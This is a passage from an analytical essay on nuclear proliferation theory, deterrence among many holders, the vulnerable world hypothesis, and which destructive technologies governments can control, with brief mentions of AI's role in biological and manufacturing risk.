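Bueno de Mesquita and Riker (1982), in *An Assessment of the Merits of Selective Nuclear Proliferation*, assume that a conflict between a nuclear state and a non-nuclear one may become nuclear, but that one between two nuclear states probably won't, because both fear retaliation. The risk then depends on the number of pairs in which only one state has the bomb. If n of the N states in a region have it, there are n(N − n) such pairs. A region of four states has three such pairs when one state has the bomb, four when two do, three when three do, and none when all four do. In this model, the risk rises at first as the bomb spreads, then falls to zero once every state has it.

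The same formula gives a much less hopeful answer for the world as a whole. The United Nations has 193 members. With nine nuclear-armed states there are 1,656 unequal pairs, with ten there would be 1,830, and the number would keep rising until about half of all countries had the bomb. By this formula, any likely amount of proliferation would therefore increase the danger. This is why Bueno de Mesquita and Riker favored selective spread, to non-nuclear states that already face a nuclear-armed enemy.

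Much depends on how safe two nuclear states are with each other. In the region of four, going from one holder to four replaces three unequal pairs with six equal ones. This reduces the risk only if an equal pair is less than half as dangerous as an unequal one. Nuclear states have fought many wars against non-nuclear ones since 1945, and none of those wars became nuclear, so equal pairs would have to be safer still. A war between two holders would also probably be worse, because both sides could use the bomb.

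In *Nuclear proliferation and the probability of nuclear war* (1981), Intriligator and Brito extended their work on two nuclear arsenals to more than two. They argued that new nuclear-armed states can restrain existing ones, because an attacker must consider both its victim and the states that stay out of the war.

Suppose A, B and C have 300 missiles each, and each missile has an even chance of destroying one enemy missile. If A fires everything at B, it destroys about 150 missiles and has none left. Even if B never fired back, A would be helpless against C, which still has all 300. If only A and B had missiles, A would not face this third threat. Waltz similarly argued that the Soviet Union had to worry that an attack in Europe might provoke Britain or France to retaliate, which might then bring in the United States.

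The argument applies only to deliberate attacks. A government can take bystanders into account when it plans a war, but not when a faulty radar or a panicking officer starts one. The argument also depends on A and B both anticipating the threat from C, and the same logic gives C a reason to want them to fight.

### Sagan's reply

Another American political scientist, Scott Sagan, objected that armed forces have custody of nuclear weapons and often do things that are not in their country's interest. Large organizations follow routines, look for the dangers they have trained for, and protect their own budgets and traditions. They may do this even when their leaders are sensible people who badly want to avoid a nuclear war. Sagan developed the argument in a 1994 article and then in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, a 1995 book in which he and Waltz debated each other.

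Waltz and Sagan agreed on what deterrence requires. *Recasting the Proliferation Optimism-Pessimism Debate* (Knopf 2002) lists three conditions that both sides accept: no state may launch a preventive attack while its rival is still arming, both states must have forces that can survive an attack, and nobody may fire a weapon by accident or without authority. Waltz thought that states would meet these conditions because they have strong reasons to. Sagan examined whether the United States had met them, reasoning that if a country with a professional military and strong civilian control had trouble, others would have more.

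He found that senior American officers had repeatedly argued for preventive war. In September 1950 President Truman fired Major General Orvil Anderson, the head of the Air War College, for advocating it to the press. In August 1953 General Nathan Twining warned the Joint Chiefs of Staff that the United States might have to consider general war before the Soviet Union could destroy it. In November 1954 Admiral Arthur Radford, their chairman, told the National Security Council that the chiefs could guarantee a successful outcome only if the war came before the Soviet Union had "atomic plenty." Waltz expected even a rudimentary arsenal to deter any attack, but the Soviet Union had been a nuclear power for five years by then, and senior officers were still arguing for preventive war.

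Sagan also found that the armed services had resisted making their own weapons safe from attack. In the 1950s the Air Force planned to respond to a crisis by moving its bombers to overseas bases that a Soviet surprise attack could have destroyed. It changed the plan only after civilian analysts from the RAND Corporation bypassed the bomber command and briefed senior Air Force leaders. The Navy's leaders did not want missile submarines to take money from their traditional programs, and many submariners thought a submarine's job was to sink ships. The program's supporters had to seek the endorsement of a committee of civilian outsiders.

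Sagan expected worse from many new nuclear-armed states because in some the military runs the government or has a strong hold on it, and in others civilian leaders are so afraid of a coup that they promote officers for loyalty instead of competence. The National Interest's *Waltzing to Armageddon?*, a review of the debate, reports that he expected deterrence between India and Pakistan to break down eventually, a prediction that is at least clear enough to test.

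Waltz answered much of this. He thought that soldiers could be more cautious than civilians, because they dislike uncertainty and nobody knows what a nuclear battlefield would be like. He also argued that small forces are easier to control than large ones, and that the existing nuclear states had all managed to control crude early arsenals, often when their relations with their enemies were at their worst. He blamed "decades of fuzzy thinking" for the superpowers building far more weapons than they needed. Sagan replied that fuzzy thinking can also lead a country to build weapons that are easy to destroy.

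That reply seems right to me as logic, but it does not say how often such mistakes lead to war.

Sagan thinks the officers' arguments for preventive war might have prevailed if Truman and Eisenhower had not objected, though he does not claim that the United States almost launched one. Both presidents had reasons besides fear of retaliation. Truman objected on moral and political grounds, and in June 1954 Eisenhower asked a group of officers what they would do with a victory that left a ruined, starving territory from the Elbe to Vladivostok. If caution depended on leaders like these and their power to overrule the military, new nuclear states will not become cautious just by acquiring the bomb.

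### Why the models can't settle it

Fifteen years after their first paper on proliferation, the same two economists warned against relying on formal arguments of this kind. *Proliferation and the Probability of War* (Brito and Intriligator, 1996) points out that one has to know how much each state's likelihood of starting a war changes as the number of nuclear-armed states grows, not just whether it rises or falls.

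If nine holders each have a q of 0.50%, the total annual risk is about 4.5%. A tenth holder might make everyone more careful, but the total would still rise to 4.6% if q fell only to 0.46%. It would drop to 4.4% if q fell to 0.44%. A theory that predicts only that holders will be more careful therefore can't determine whether the total will rise or fall. More generally, a new holder lowers the total only if it reduces the risk from the others by more than it adds itself. Brito and Intriligator thought that most models in economics and political science could not supply such numbers, and they advised caution about the whole formal debate.

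They also thought that proliferation probably affects the risk of nuclear war mainly through accidents and other inadvertent acts. Splitting q into two parts shows why this is plausible. Let d be a holder's annual chance of starting a war deliberately and a its chance of starting one by accident, so the total risk is about n(d + a). Fear of retaliation can lower d but has much less effect on a. If d is 0.4% and a is 0.1%, the total risk with two holders is 1%. Even if deterrence reduces d to zero, the total is 0.9% with nine holders and 2% with 20.

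This calculation is weakest in assuming that every holder has the same a. A country with a few unassembled warheads in a vault has far fewer ways to start a war by accident than one with hundreds of missiles ready to launch. Sagan therefore wanted the United States and Russia to become more like some of the newer holders, with very small forces, civilian control of the warheads, and the parts of each weapon stored away from the missiles and aircraft. But such a force may be easier to destroy in a surprise attack, so a frightened government may assemble and disperse its weapons just when an accident would be most dangerous.

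Knopf adds that the theory that is right more often may not lead to the better policy. Suppose, with invented numbers, that giving two rivals the bomb removes a 10% chance of a conventional war that would kill a million people, but creates a 1% chance of a nuclear war that would kill 50 million. The optimists would be right 99% of the time, but expected deaths would rise from 100,000 to 500,000. If the nuclear war would kill only 5 million, expected deaths would fall to 50,000. Knopf thinks nuclear weapons stabilize and destabilize a rivalry at the same time, so a government has to weigh one effect against the other even when it knows which is usually stronger.

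### What changes with three rivals

The calculations so far cover each holder or pair of holders separately, so they omit dangers that appear only when at least three rivals watch one another.

When another state gets nuclear weapons, each state may have to prepare for two enemies at once. Under the earlier assumptions, 100 surviving missiles deter a rival, and each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying one missile. Two equal rivals therefore need 200 missiles each. If there are three equal rivals and two of them might attack together, each missile faces two attacking missiles and only a quarter survive, so each state needs 400 to have 100 left. If each state wants 100 left for each attacker, it needs 800. In that case, adding the third state raises the world total from 400 missiles to 2,400.

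Governments that want to match their enemies' combined numbers have an even harder problem, because three armed rivals can't each have as many missiles as the other two together. If A has as many as B and C combined, and B has as many as A and C combined, then C must have none. An arms race with that goal therefore has no end. A government whose missiles are on submarines that nobody can find has much less need to match its enemies' numbers, because those missiles would survive an attack.

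The superpowers worried about a third party even when it was weak. In 1972 American defense officials wanted an option to strike China during a war with the Soviet Union, so that China would not come out of the war as the dominant nuclear power. This complicates the argument that bystanders encourage restraint, because a government that fears a bystander may avoid war, but it may also build more weapons and plan to attack the bystander too.

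A defense against one state can also frighten another. Gregory Koblentz of George Mason University calls this a "security trilemma" in the Los Angeles Times' *How to keep future cold wars cold*. American missile defenses aimed at Iran and North Korea, for instance, have alarmed Russia and China. If China makes its forces more secure against the United States, India may feel threatened and add to its own, and Pakistan may then respond to India. All of these governments can end up with more weapons even if none of them is aggressive. Two rivals could agree to stop, but in a chain like this, the limit each government would accept depends on a state that may not be part of the talks.

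A larger number of nuclear-armed states also makes it harder to know who attacked. If there are nine and one is attacked, it has eight suspects, though the path of a missile would usually rule out most of them. Waltz did not think this would tempt anyone to attack anonymously, because no attacker could be sure of staying hidden. The arithmetic mostly supports him. If a state would gain 10 from an attack and lose 100 from retaliation, a chance of discovery above 10% is enough to deter it. But the victim may also blame the wrong state. Waltz imagined a country using someone else's anonymous attack as an excuse to strike a nuclear-armed Libya. He took this as a reason for Libya to behave well, but good behavior would not protect it from an honest mistake. Attacks on computers and warning systems are harder to trace than missiles because they leave no visible path.

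A third nuclear-armed state may also want the other two to fight. In the example with 300 missiles each, a war between A and B would leave C the strongest of the three without firing a shot. C therefore has a motive to provoke one, which is known as a catalytic war. Doing so would be extremely risky, since A or B might discover the plan or strike C as a precaution, and a rational C would probably not try it. But nine nuclear-armed states form 84 possible groups of three, and any member of a group could provoke a war between the other two.

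Crises can also overlap by accident. In the autumn of 1969, while the Soviet Union was making nuclear threats against China over a border conflict, President Nixon secretly put American nuclear forces on alert to press the Soviet Union for help in ending the Vietnam War. Soviet leaders noticed the alert but were unsure what it meant, and they may have connected it with China. China put its own forces on alert for fear of a Soviet attack, and senior American officials did not know whether the Chinese were reacting to the United States. If there had been only two nuclear-armed states, each could at least have assumed that the other's alert was directed at it. No harm came of the confusion, and it may even have made the Soviet Union more careful.

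### Alliances and trade

Nuclear-armed states also have allies, and a state's safety depends partly on who would join an attack on it and who would help defend it. *Networks of Military Alliances, Wars, and International Trade* (Jackson and Nei, 2015) models a country as vulnerable if another country and some of its allies are stronger than the target and its remaining allies, after allowing for any advantage that technology gives the defense. A network of alliances is stable if no country is vulnerable, no two countries could form a new alliance that would let them conquer someone, and every existing alliance protects its members. Maintaining alliances takes resources, so countries drop any they don't need.

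The example of three equally strong countries shows why a stable peace is so hard to achieve. If none of them are allies, any two can join forces and conquer the third. If two are allies, they can already do so. If all three are allies, two can still turn on the third. Jackson and Nei prove that in larger groups too, no network of alliances is both peaceful and stable without trade, whatever the military technology.

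Nuclear weapons produce stability only if every country has them. Suppose they give the defender a three-to-one advantage. Two of the three countries can then no longer conquer the third, and since no country needs allies, the stable network has no alliances. But if only one country has the bomb, it can join one of the others and conquer the third. Bueno de Mesquita and Riker found a similar pattern by counting pairs of countries, with peace when all of them have nuclear weapons but not when only some do.

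In the real world, only nine countries have nuclear weapons and there are many alliances, so Jackson and Nei conclude that nuclear weapons cannot be the whole explanation for the decline in war. They point to trade, which leads countries to keep alliances for economic reasons even when they don't need them for defense, so each country has more potential defenders. Countries also lose more by attacking a trading partner. The average country had about 2.5 alliances between 1816 and 1950 and about 10.5 between 1951 and 2003. The chance that an alliance would still exist five years later rose from about 70% to 95%. World exports grew from 7% of output in 1950 to 25% in 2012.

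One limitation is that the model treats a nuclear weapon as a stronger defense. It assumes that a coalition strong enough to win will find the war worth fighting, whereas deterrence depends on threatening so much damage that winning would not be worth it. A country that could not stop an invasion might still deter one by threatening the invader's cities. The model leaves out this possibility because it considers only who would win.

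The number of wars per country fell by about two thirds between the period from 1820 to 1959 and the period from 1960 to 2000. The number per pair of countries fell by more than 90%, but that figure exaggerates the decline because the number of countries grew from 23 in 1816 to 192 in 2003, and most of the new pairs were too far apart or too weak to fight each other. Trade, incomes, democracy and nuclear arsenals all grew during the same decades, and Jackson and Nei acknowledge that they can't tell from the data which of these changes caused the decline.

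## Why might the technology have to stay in a few hands?

The models described so far deal almost entirely with states. A state has cities to lose, a government that wants to stay in power, and a location its enemies know. A small group may have none of these, so the case for tight control gets stronger once a weapon can spread beyond governments.

People who favor tight control want it to limit the number of holders, so that fewer could start a war. They also want it to keep the weapon from undeterrable actors, whom the threat of retaliation does not restrain because nobody can identify them, they have nothing to lose, or they want destruction. Supporters of control want the list of suspects to be short enough that a victim can tell who attacked. They also want build-ups to be slow and visible, so that rivals have time to respond.

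Control can succeed at one of these jobs and fail at another. Forty responsible states could keep a weapon from every terrorist group, but there would still be forty holders. Two superpowers could share a monopoly on a weapon that each could mass-produce in secret within a week. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a proposal for how states should handle advanced AI, uses deterrence to constrain what rival states intend to do and nonproliferation to constrain what rogue actors are able to do. It treats mutual assured destruction as workable only if the weapons stay with rational actors, a condition that restricts who has them without specifying how many do.

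### The argument in five steps

The core of the case concerns undeterrable actors, and it has five premises:

1. Deterrence restrains only those who fear retaliation and expect the victim to identify them.
2. If enough people can get the key technology, some of them will be undeterrable.
3. One such person or group, or a modest number acting separately, could cause a catastrophe.
4. Once they have the weapon, no defense can reliably stop them.
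5. Only control of the key technology by a few groups can keep it from them.

If all five are true, no standoff can last unless a few groups control the technology.

The premise about who fears retaliation is close to true by definition, but it excludes fewer people than one might think. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) gives suicide terrorists as an example of people on whom it is hard to impose any cost. But Torres (2016) points out in *Who would destroy the world?* that most terrorists want something that requires a functioning world. The Irish Republican Army could not have reclaimed Northern Ireland by annihilating humanity. A much smaller set of people might want total destruction, such as members of apocalyptic cults, some extreme environmentalists, and killers who want to take as many people with them as they can.

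Still, a group that would never end the world might destroy one city if it expected to get away with it. In the earlier example, any chance of discovery above 10% deterred a state that would gain 10 from an anonymous attack and lose 100 from retaliation. A group with no cities of its own might lose only 20, so the chance of discovery would have to exceed 50% to deter it. Discovery is also less likely when the weapon is homemade, because almost anyone could have made it.

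### Easy nukes

In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of a nuclear chain reaction. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very hard to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if Szilard had found that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, a metal object and a battery. He calls this case "easy nukes."

The secret would probably get out. To persuade other physicists to stop publishing, Szilard would have to tell them why, which would spread the secret further. A government could close every physics department, but the dismissed physicists would speculate about the reason, and some would work it out. Seizing the materials would be just as hard, since glass and metal are everywhere. Bostrom expects that nihilists, extortionists and people who just wanted to see what would happen would destroy many cities.

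The danger in this case is that hundreds of people would each destroy a city, with no need to coordinate. A single bomb would not end civilization. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to this group, the "apocalyptic residual" mentioned earlier. In a world of eight billion, that is more than 8,000 people.

A weapon that does more harm per use can threaten civilization even if it is harder to make. Bostrom thinks most cities would probably survive if five semi-skilled people needed a year to make one bulky bomb of a few kilotons. But if the same five people could spend that year making a pathogen that kills billions, he thinks civilization would probably last only a few years.

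Suppose a million people could each cause a catastrophe, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of choosing to. The chance that at least one of them does is about 63%, using the earlier formula for cumulative risk with people in place of years.

| People able to cause a catastrophe | If 1 in 10 million would | If 1 in a million would | If 1 in 100,000 would |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0001% | 0.001% | 0.01% |
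| 1,000 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% |
| 1 million | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |

Nobody has measured how likely a person with the technology is to cause a catastrophe. Across the plausible rates, the chance that at least one of a million people does so ranges from unlikely to nearly certain. The rate depends on competence as well as motive. If each person has a one-in-a-million chance of trying and every attempt succeeds, the chance of a catastrophe is 63%, but it falls to about 10% if only one attempt in ten succeeds. If one in a million is instead each person's chance of causing a catastrophe per year, a catastrophe within five years is more than 99% likely.

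The calculation also assumes that each person decides independently. Suppose instead that the million people belong to 1,000 movements of 1,000 members each, and that the members of a movement always act alike. Each person's chance of attacking is still one in a million, but the chance of any attack falls to 0.1%, though a thousand people would take part if one came. Imitation can also link people's decisions. Bostrom expects that one nuclear attack would give other people the idea, making hundreds of attacks more likely after the first. Imitation therefore matters a great deal for city-destroying bombs, but hardly at all for a pathogen that needs only one release.

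Bostrom estimates that halving the residual, instead of restricting the weapon, would cut this kind of risk by only 5 or 10%, because nobody knows how many attackers a future catastrophe would require. Suppose the number is equally likely to fall anywhere on a logarithmic scale from one to 100,000. A residual of 8,000 would then have a 78% chance of being large enough to cause the catastrophe, and a residual of 4,000 would have a 72% chance. Restrictions on access have to be very tight to reduce the risk much. Keeping the weapon from half the population would achieve as little as halving the residual, but limiting it to one person in a thousand would leave about eight dangerous people and a risk of 18%.

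People who don't want a catastrophe can still cause one by mistake. Torres imagines 500 people who each have a doomsday button and a 1% chance per decade of pressing it accidentally. The chance that someone does so within a decade is about 99%. It would be about 9% with nine people and about 2% with two.

The number of people who can use a weapon may be much larger than the number of states that own it. Bostrom cites claims that American presidents delegated launch authority several levels down the chain of command for much of the Cold War. He also notes that the plotters of the August 1991 coup attempt at one point held all three of the Soviet Union's nuclear briefcases.

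### Are small groups becoming more dangerous?

Easy nukes is an invented case, so even a critic who accepts everything about it can question whether anything like it will ever exist. The economist Robin Hanson raised this question in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a 2018 blog post on Bostrom's argument. He had not yet seen data over time showing that individuals and small groups could do more and more damage with any of guns, germs, planes or computers, though many people in technology were saying so.

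The researcher Anders Sandberg looked for a trend in the damage that small actors could do and found no strong one. An index of how deadly weapons are rose at an accelerating rate up to the hydrogen bomb. But per dollar, nuclear weapons were about as deadly as the AK-47 rifle, and the heavier weapons needed large support teams.

In *Myth of the Lone Villain*, the writer Kevin Kelly claims that one person working alone today can kill no more people than one person could 2,000 years ago, which is at most several hundred. The 19 hijackers of September 11, 2001 killed about 3,000 people, or roughly 150 each. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people, and its two bombs killed between 100,000 and 400,000, or about one to three per employee. Kelly thinks the number one person can kill has not risen because more powerful weapons need more people to build and run them, and the more people a plotter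 has to recruit, the more of them will refuse or object.

This is a good explanation of why mass murder by individuals has stayed limited, but the Manhattan Project is a poor example of it. Most of those 130,000 people worked on inventing the bomb and producing its material, and a single bomber crew delivered it to Hiroshima. A thief, or someone who copies a finished design, avoids most of the work that Kelly counts. The security expert Bruce Schneier sees the opposite trend. His *Are We Becoming More Moral Faster Than We're Becoming More Dangerous?* argues that a single attacker or small group can now cause more destruction than ever before. They may both be right, because Schneier is talking about what attackers could do and Kelly mostly about what they have done.

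AI could also replace the helpers a lone attacker would need. Kelly accepts this but expects society to use the same systems to catch him. In biology, at least, AI can already give an attacker some of that help. *Superintelligence Strategy* reports that some leading AI systems without safeguards against biological weapons outperform experts on many virology tests.

The lack of a past trend is also weak evidence against a sudden jump. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, recalls that Admiral William Leahy, a senior American officer who had taught physics and chemistry, said the atomic bomb would never go off, and that he spoke as an expert in explosives. A chart of explosives up to 1944 would not have shown that he was wrong. Nielsen thinks the real disagreement is over whether "recipes for ruin" exist, meaning cheap and simple instructions for something catastrophic.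 He does not think anyone can test this in the usual way, because it concerns all possible future technologies.

The world is safe from homemade nuclear bombs mainly because of one bottleneck, the scarcity of nuclear material. Nielsen estimates that the energy in a one-kiloton explosion would cost only about $50,000 if bought as electricity. The weapons designer Ted Taylor believed that a crude bomb would be simple to make for anyone who already had the plutonium. The material is scarce because of facts about physics and industry that could have been different.

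Hanson also objects to building policy around such possibilities. He worries that planning for very unlikely disasters will produce bad policy, just as lawyers say that "bad cases make bad law." For every extreme scenario that favors more control, one can invent another that favors less, and it is very hard to weigh them against each other. Bostrom said little about the dangers of stronger government because he considered them well known. Hanson replied that anyone who looks for new benefits of control should look just as hard for new harms. His objection means that the mere possibility that the five premises are true is not enough to justify acting on them, though it does not refute any of them.

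### Would defense or control stop the attacker?

When retaliation cannot work, defenders have to block the attack itself, and *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* warns that this may be hopeless if a technology is much easier to turn into a weapon than to defend against. Biology may be such a case. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study that suggests attackers currently have the advantage in biology, and adds that AI may increase that advantage.

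*Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* takes the opposite view, that most dangerous inventions will probably have technical antidotes. Cheap vaccines and better protective equipment could defeat an engineered disease, and a bomb would do less harm if people lived farther apart. Faster progress would also shorten the wait between the danger and the antidote, but a weapon could still do its damage before the antidote is ready. A vaccine that takes a year is a good defense against a disease that spreads slowly, but a poor one against a disease that kills billions in six months. So the premise that defense will fail holds for only some weapons, and no general argument can settle it in advance.

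A badly aimed restriction could also leave a dangerous technology mostly with the people least likely to follow rules. For example, lasers may offer a cheaper way to enrich uranium, for power plants or for bombs. According to the same essay, if governments banned the method, companies such as GE and Hitachi would obey, but North Korea probably would not.

The premise about control fails for a different reason with easy nukes, which could be made from common materials such as glass and batteries. No small group could control the world's supply of these materials. Keeping a technology in a few hands helps only if making it requires a scarce ingredient.

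### If any state could build a bomb

A thought experiment by someone who claims no expertise in nuclear strategy supposes that in 1950 the world learned how to make a nuclear bomb from ordinary uranium and conventional explosives. In reality, ordinary uranium will not explode this way, and enriching it takes a large industrial effort. Between this world of easy nukes and the real one is a case in which any government could have the bomb, but few individuals could.

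Uranium would be easier to control than glass because governments could guard the mines, but there are large deposits in North America, the Soviet Union, China, India and several parts of Africa, so any determined state could get some. The means of delivery would then be scarce, since nobody had intercontinental missiles in 1950 and few countries had long-range bombers. A poor country could still hide a bomb on a cargo ship and send it to an enemy's port. It could not afford submarines to protect its own weapons, and a landlocked country could not use them at all. Many states would therefore have weapons that were easy to destroy and hard to trace, while deterrence requires the opposite.

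At one extreme, the result might be a world government that watches everyone. Short of that, the major governments might form a close alliance, or a few rival empires might each police their own territory and punish any state that disobeyed. With less coordination, the superpowers might fight nuclear proxy wars, or every region might have a standoff like the one between India and Pakistan. At the other extreme, states would break up and rebels would use bombs more or less at random. The author guesses that the rival empires are the most likely outcome and perhaps the best available. There would be fewer wars between states than in real history, but some would be nuclear, and civil wars would become far more dangerous.

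The great powers would have a strong reason to police everyone else if local nuclear wars tended to draw them in. If those wars stayed local, the great powers might tolerate them, much as governments now tolerate distant civil wars.

These are guesses, and no evidence bears on them directly, but they separate two kinds of failure. In several of the middle outcomes, dozens of states have the bomb, someone uses one every few years, and civilization survives. That would be terrible, and it would not be a stable standoff, but it would be far less bad than a world where thousands of individuals can each destroy a city. Speed also matters, because if the bomb spread to the same states over a century instead of a decade, they would have time to build safer forces and agree on rules.

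### Build-ups too fast to follow

Even if only sensible states have the technology, one of them may gain a decisive lead before the others notice. In *War, Interdependence, and Nanotechnology*, Treder (2005) feared this could happen with molecular manufacturing, a proposed way of building products atom by atom with tiny automated machines. Treder, who had co-founded a think tank on the subject, argued that the technology would not reproduce the Cold War balance.

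A molecular weapons program would be much harder to detect than a nuclear program, which needs a large research effort and heavy industry that other countries can track. Engineers could test new designs quickly and cheaply, and once a government approved one, it could produce vast numbers overnight. No country would know how strong its neighbors might soon be. Treder also expected more countries to have this technology than have nuclear weapons, so more regional disputes could get out of control. Attacks would leave less time to respond and would hit visible targets more precisely, which would give an advantage to whoever struck first. Armed groups inside a state could use the same machines, which would likely lead to coups, civil wars and terrorism.

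He added that countries able to make everything at home would have less reason to trade. If Jackson and Nei are right that trade helps keep alliances together, this would remove another support for peace.

Treder describes machines that produce their own weight in goods every day. If the goods were more such machines, one would become about a thousand in ten days and a million in twenty. This speed is important because a group could go from an empty warehouse to an army between monthly inspections.

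The technology remains hypothetical. GiveWell's *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* (2015) found no consensus that it is feasible, and Treder and Phoenix, in *Small Machines, Big Choices*, call it "prospective." *My thoughts on nanotechnology strategy research as an EA* expects a long period of development with clear warning signs. Those signs would give governments time to prepare, but would not help anyone detect a secret build-up once the technology arrived. Treder granted that uncertainty about a rival's strength could make governments more cautious, but thought it might equally tempt them to attack early.

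Automated factories raise the same worry even if they don't build things atom by atom. In a paper for the Foresight Institute, the physicist Mark Gubrud argued that any fully automated system of arms production would make a confrontation unstable, even between two roughly equal sides. Each would feel pressure to begin a full-scale build-up before the other did. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that factories run by AI and robots might double their output every few years or even months.

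In Schelling's example, a country with 400 missiles keeps its deterrent until its rival has more than 800. If the rival also starts with 400 and doubles its force every two and a half years, the country has that long to notice and respond. A rival that doubled its force every three months would leave the country only three months, and Kaysen's reassurance about slow deployments would no longer hold.

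Limiting the number of holders does little about the danger of a build-up, because two holders are enough for it to arise. They would need inspections good enough to reveal a build-up, or forces that could survive one. Treder rejected both a ban on the technology and a hands-off approach. In the interview *Revolution in a Box*, his think tank called for preventing both an arms race and a monopoly by one nation, bloc or company.

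### How few is few enough?

None of the five premises specifies how many states can hold the technology. They require that holders fear retaliation and that a victim can identify its attacker. Forty governments might meet these requirements, while one cult would not. If one holder in a million is undeterrable, the chance that at least one is undeterrable is 0.0002% with two holders and 0.004% with forty. Bostrom similarly argues that a handful of nuclear-armed holders is not very alarming if only one in a million of those able to launch a first strike would choose to. Rulers are not a random sample of humanity, so their rate may be higher. But even at one in a thousand, the chance with forty holders would be only about 4%.

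Accidents give a better reason to limit the number of holders, because each new holder adds to the risk of one even if deterrence works perfectly. But the risk rises steadily, so there is no particular number at which a standoff becomes impossible. Forty careful holders, each with a 0.1% chance per decade of causing a catastrophe by mistake, would be safer than nine with a 1% chance each.

The case for keeping catastrophic weapons from actors who can't be deterred is therefore much stronger than the case for limiting them to any particular small number of states. Even *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, which rejects worldwide surveillance as worse than the danger it is meant to prevent, accepts that somewhat stricter policing of specific technologies such as nuclear weapons could reduce that danger. A tenth careful government with the bomb would add to the risk of accidents and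 to the rivalries described earlier, but deterrence would not work at all on an apocalyptic cult with the bomb, however few others had it.

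## Which destructive technologies can a few groups control?

Governments might be unable to keep a weapon from undeterrable actors even if they all agreed that they should. This would be true of Bostrom's hypothetical "easy nukes". Real nuclear weapons are much harder to make, which is partly why they have spread to only nine states in 80 years. The reasons for this difference in difficulty are mostly physical and economic, and they can change as technology improves.

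### What makes control possible

Governments can count and guard a scarce material that a weapon requires, such as the plutonium or highly enriched uranium in a nuclear bomb. This control weakens if anyone finds a substitute or a cheaper way to produce the material. It also weakens as stocks grow, because a thief needs only a tiny share of them.

Large plants take years to build, and satellites and spies can find them. Jeanloz and Stubbs (2018), in *Governance and Security Through Stability*, attribute the success of nuclear diplomacy partly to the years or decades that countries needed to develop the weapons and delivery systems. Better production methods can make plants smaller and reduce the warning time. Molecular manufacturing, if it ever works, would be the extreme case.

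Skills that come only with practice, known as tacit knowledge, slow the spread of a technology because a rival who copies the documents may still need years to train a team. Automated equipment makes these skills less important, as does software that helps beginners find out what went wrong.

When only a few firms sell something essential, governments can require them to check who is buying. But new firms tend to enter profitable markets. For decades only the largest developed countries could put anything into orbit, but now small countries, businesses and even groups of private citizens do it. Trager (2022) reports in *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies* that most companies that make DNA to order screen their customers voluntarily but some do not, so he wants a mandatory worldwide rule.

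A technology is also easier to control if it has few civilian uses, because a ban then does the public little harm. A government can restrict plutonium without hurting many businesses, but it can't do the same with computers. Technologies tend to gain uses as they get cheaper, and each new use adds people whom a restriction would hurt.

Finally, control lasts longer if copying is expensive. A country that has built one enrichment plant must spend heavily to build another, while a stolen program can run on thousands of computers the same day. Trager points out that autonomous weapons fall into both categories. Building a large swarm of armed drones may take a large organization's resources, but the software that runs them spreads easily.

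AI may make copying easier in other fields too. Some developers of AI tools for biology publish only part of how they work, in some cases to limit misuse. *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, describes a test of whether AI agents can reconstruct such tools from what is public. The institute expects agents to get better at this, which would make withholding a tool less useful.

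An attacker has to overcome every barrier, so one strong barrier can be enough. Suppose a group has a 50% chance each of getting the design, the skills and the equipment, but only a 1% chance of getting the material. If these chances are independent, it has about a 0.1% chance of building the weapon. Even if the design, skills and equipment became freely available, its chance would rise only to 1%. If instead the chance of getting the material rose to 50%, its chance of building the weapon would rise to about 6%. Nuclear control relies heavily on one barrier of this kind, which makes it effective for now but vulnerable to a single discovery.

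### When military and civilian uses look alike

Governments that want to limit a weapon together also need a way to know that the others are complying. Nearly every weapon is related to some civilian technology, so having civilian uses can't explain why governments manage to limit some weapons and not others. Vaynman and Volpe argue in *Dual Use Deception* that two narrower factors matter.

Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military use of a technology from civilian use. It depends on what the equipment looks like, how people develop it, where they deploy it, and how fast they could convert it from one use to the other. A battleship has heavy guns and armor that no cargo ship has, but many military drones look like civilian ones.

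The other is integration, or how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. The more widely it is used, the more inspectors can learn about things they didn't come to inspect. An inspector at a nuclear plant learns little about a country's tanks or aircraft, but one who checks every drone factory might learn a lot about the country's other weapons and its companies' trade secrets.

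Governments can most easily agree to control a technology when its military uses are easy to distinguish from its civilian ones and the technology is isolated. If the uses are hard to distinguish but the technology is isolated, governments need intrusive inspections but can safely accept them. If the uses are easy to distinguish but the technology is widely used, they can often rely on satellites and spies instead of inspections. Vaynman and Volpe call the combination of hard to distinguish and widely used a "dead zone," because governments need intrusive inspections but can't risk allowing them.

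A technology can move into or out of the dead zone. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch facilities for its space program and its long-range missiles. When the superpowers discussed a missile freeze in 1964, the United States wanted to inspect both space and missile sites, the Soviet Union refused, and the talks failed. By the early 1970s Soviet missiles were in hardened silos, while space rockets were larger and still launched from well-known centers. These advances made control easier, so the United States stopped demanding inspections and the two sides agreed on limits.

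Satellites became harder to control over the same period. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. When the superpowers tried to ban anti-satellite weapons, Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to include the American Space Shuttle, and the Americans could not prove that it was harmless. By then both countries' armed forces relied on satellites for many other purposes, and the Reagan administration thought inspections would reveal too much. Talks failed in 1978–79, 1981–82 and 1987–89.

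Civilian and military uses of nuclear technology are hard to distinguish, since the same plant can enrich uranium for power stations or bombs, but the technology is isolated from the rest of a country's armed forces. In 1967 West German officials worried that inspectors sent at Soviet urging would steal secrets from their nuclear industry. They did not mention a risk to the rest of their armed forces, and they thought inspections might help by showing the Soviet Union that West Germany was not building a bomb.

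Vaynman and Volpe tested their theory on 24 technologies, which they divided into 29 cases because some changed over time. They found strong support for the theory in 23 cases. The evidence for the dead zone is weaker, because only five cases fall into it. One of the five is motor vehicles, and the lack of a treaty on them is probably weak evidence about inspections, since few governments would have wanted a treaty anyway.

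### When inspections reveal too much

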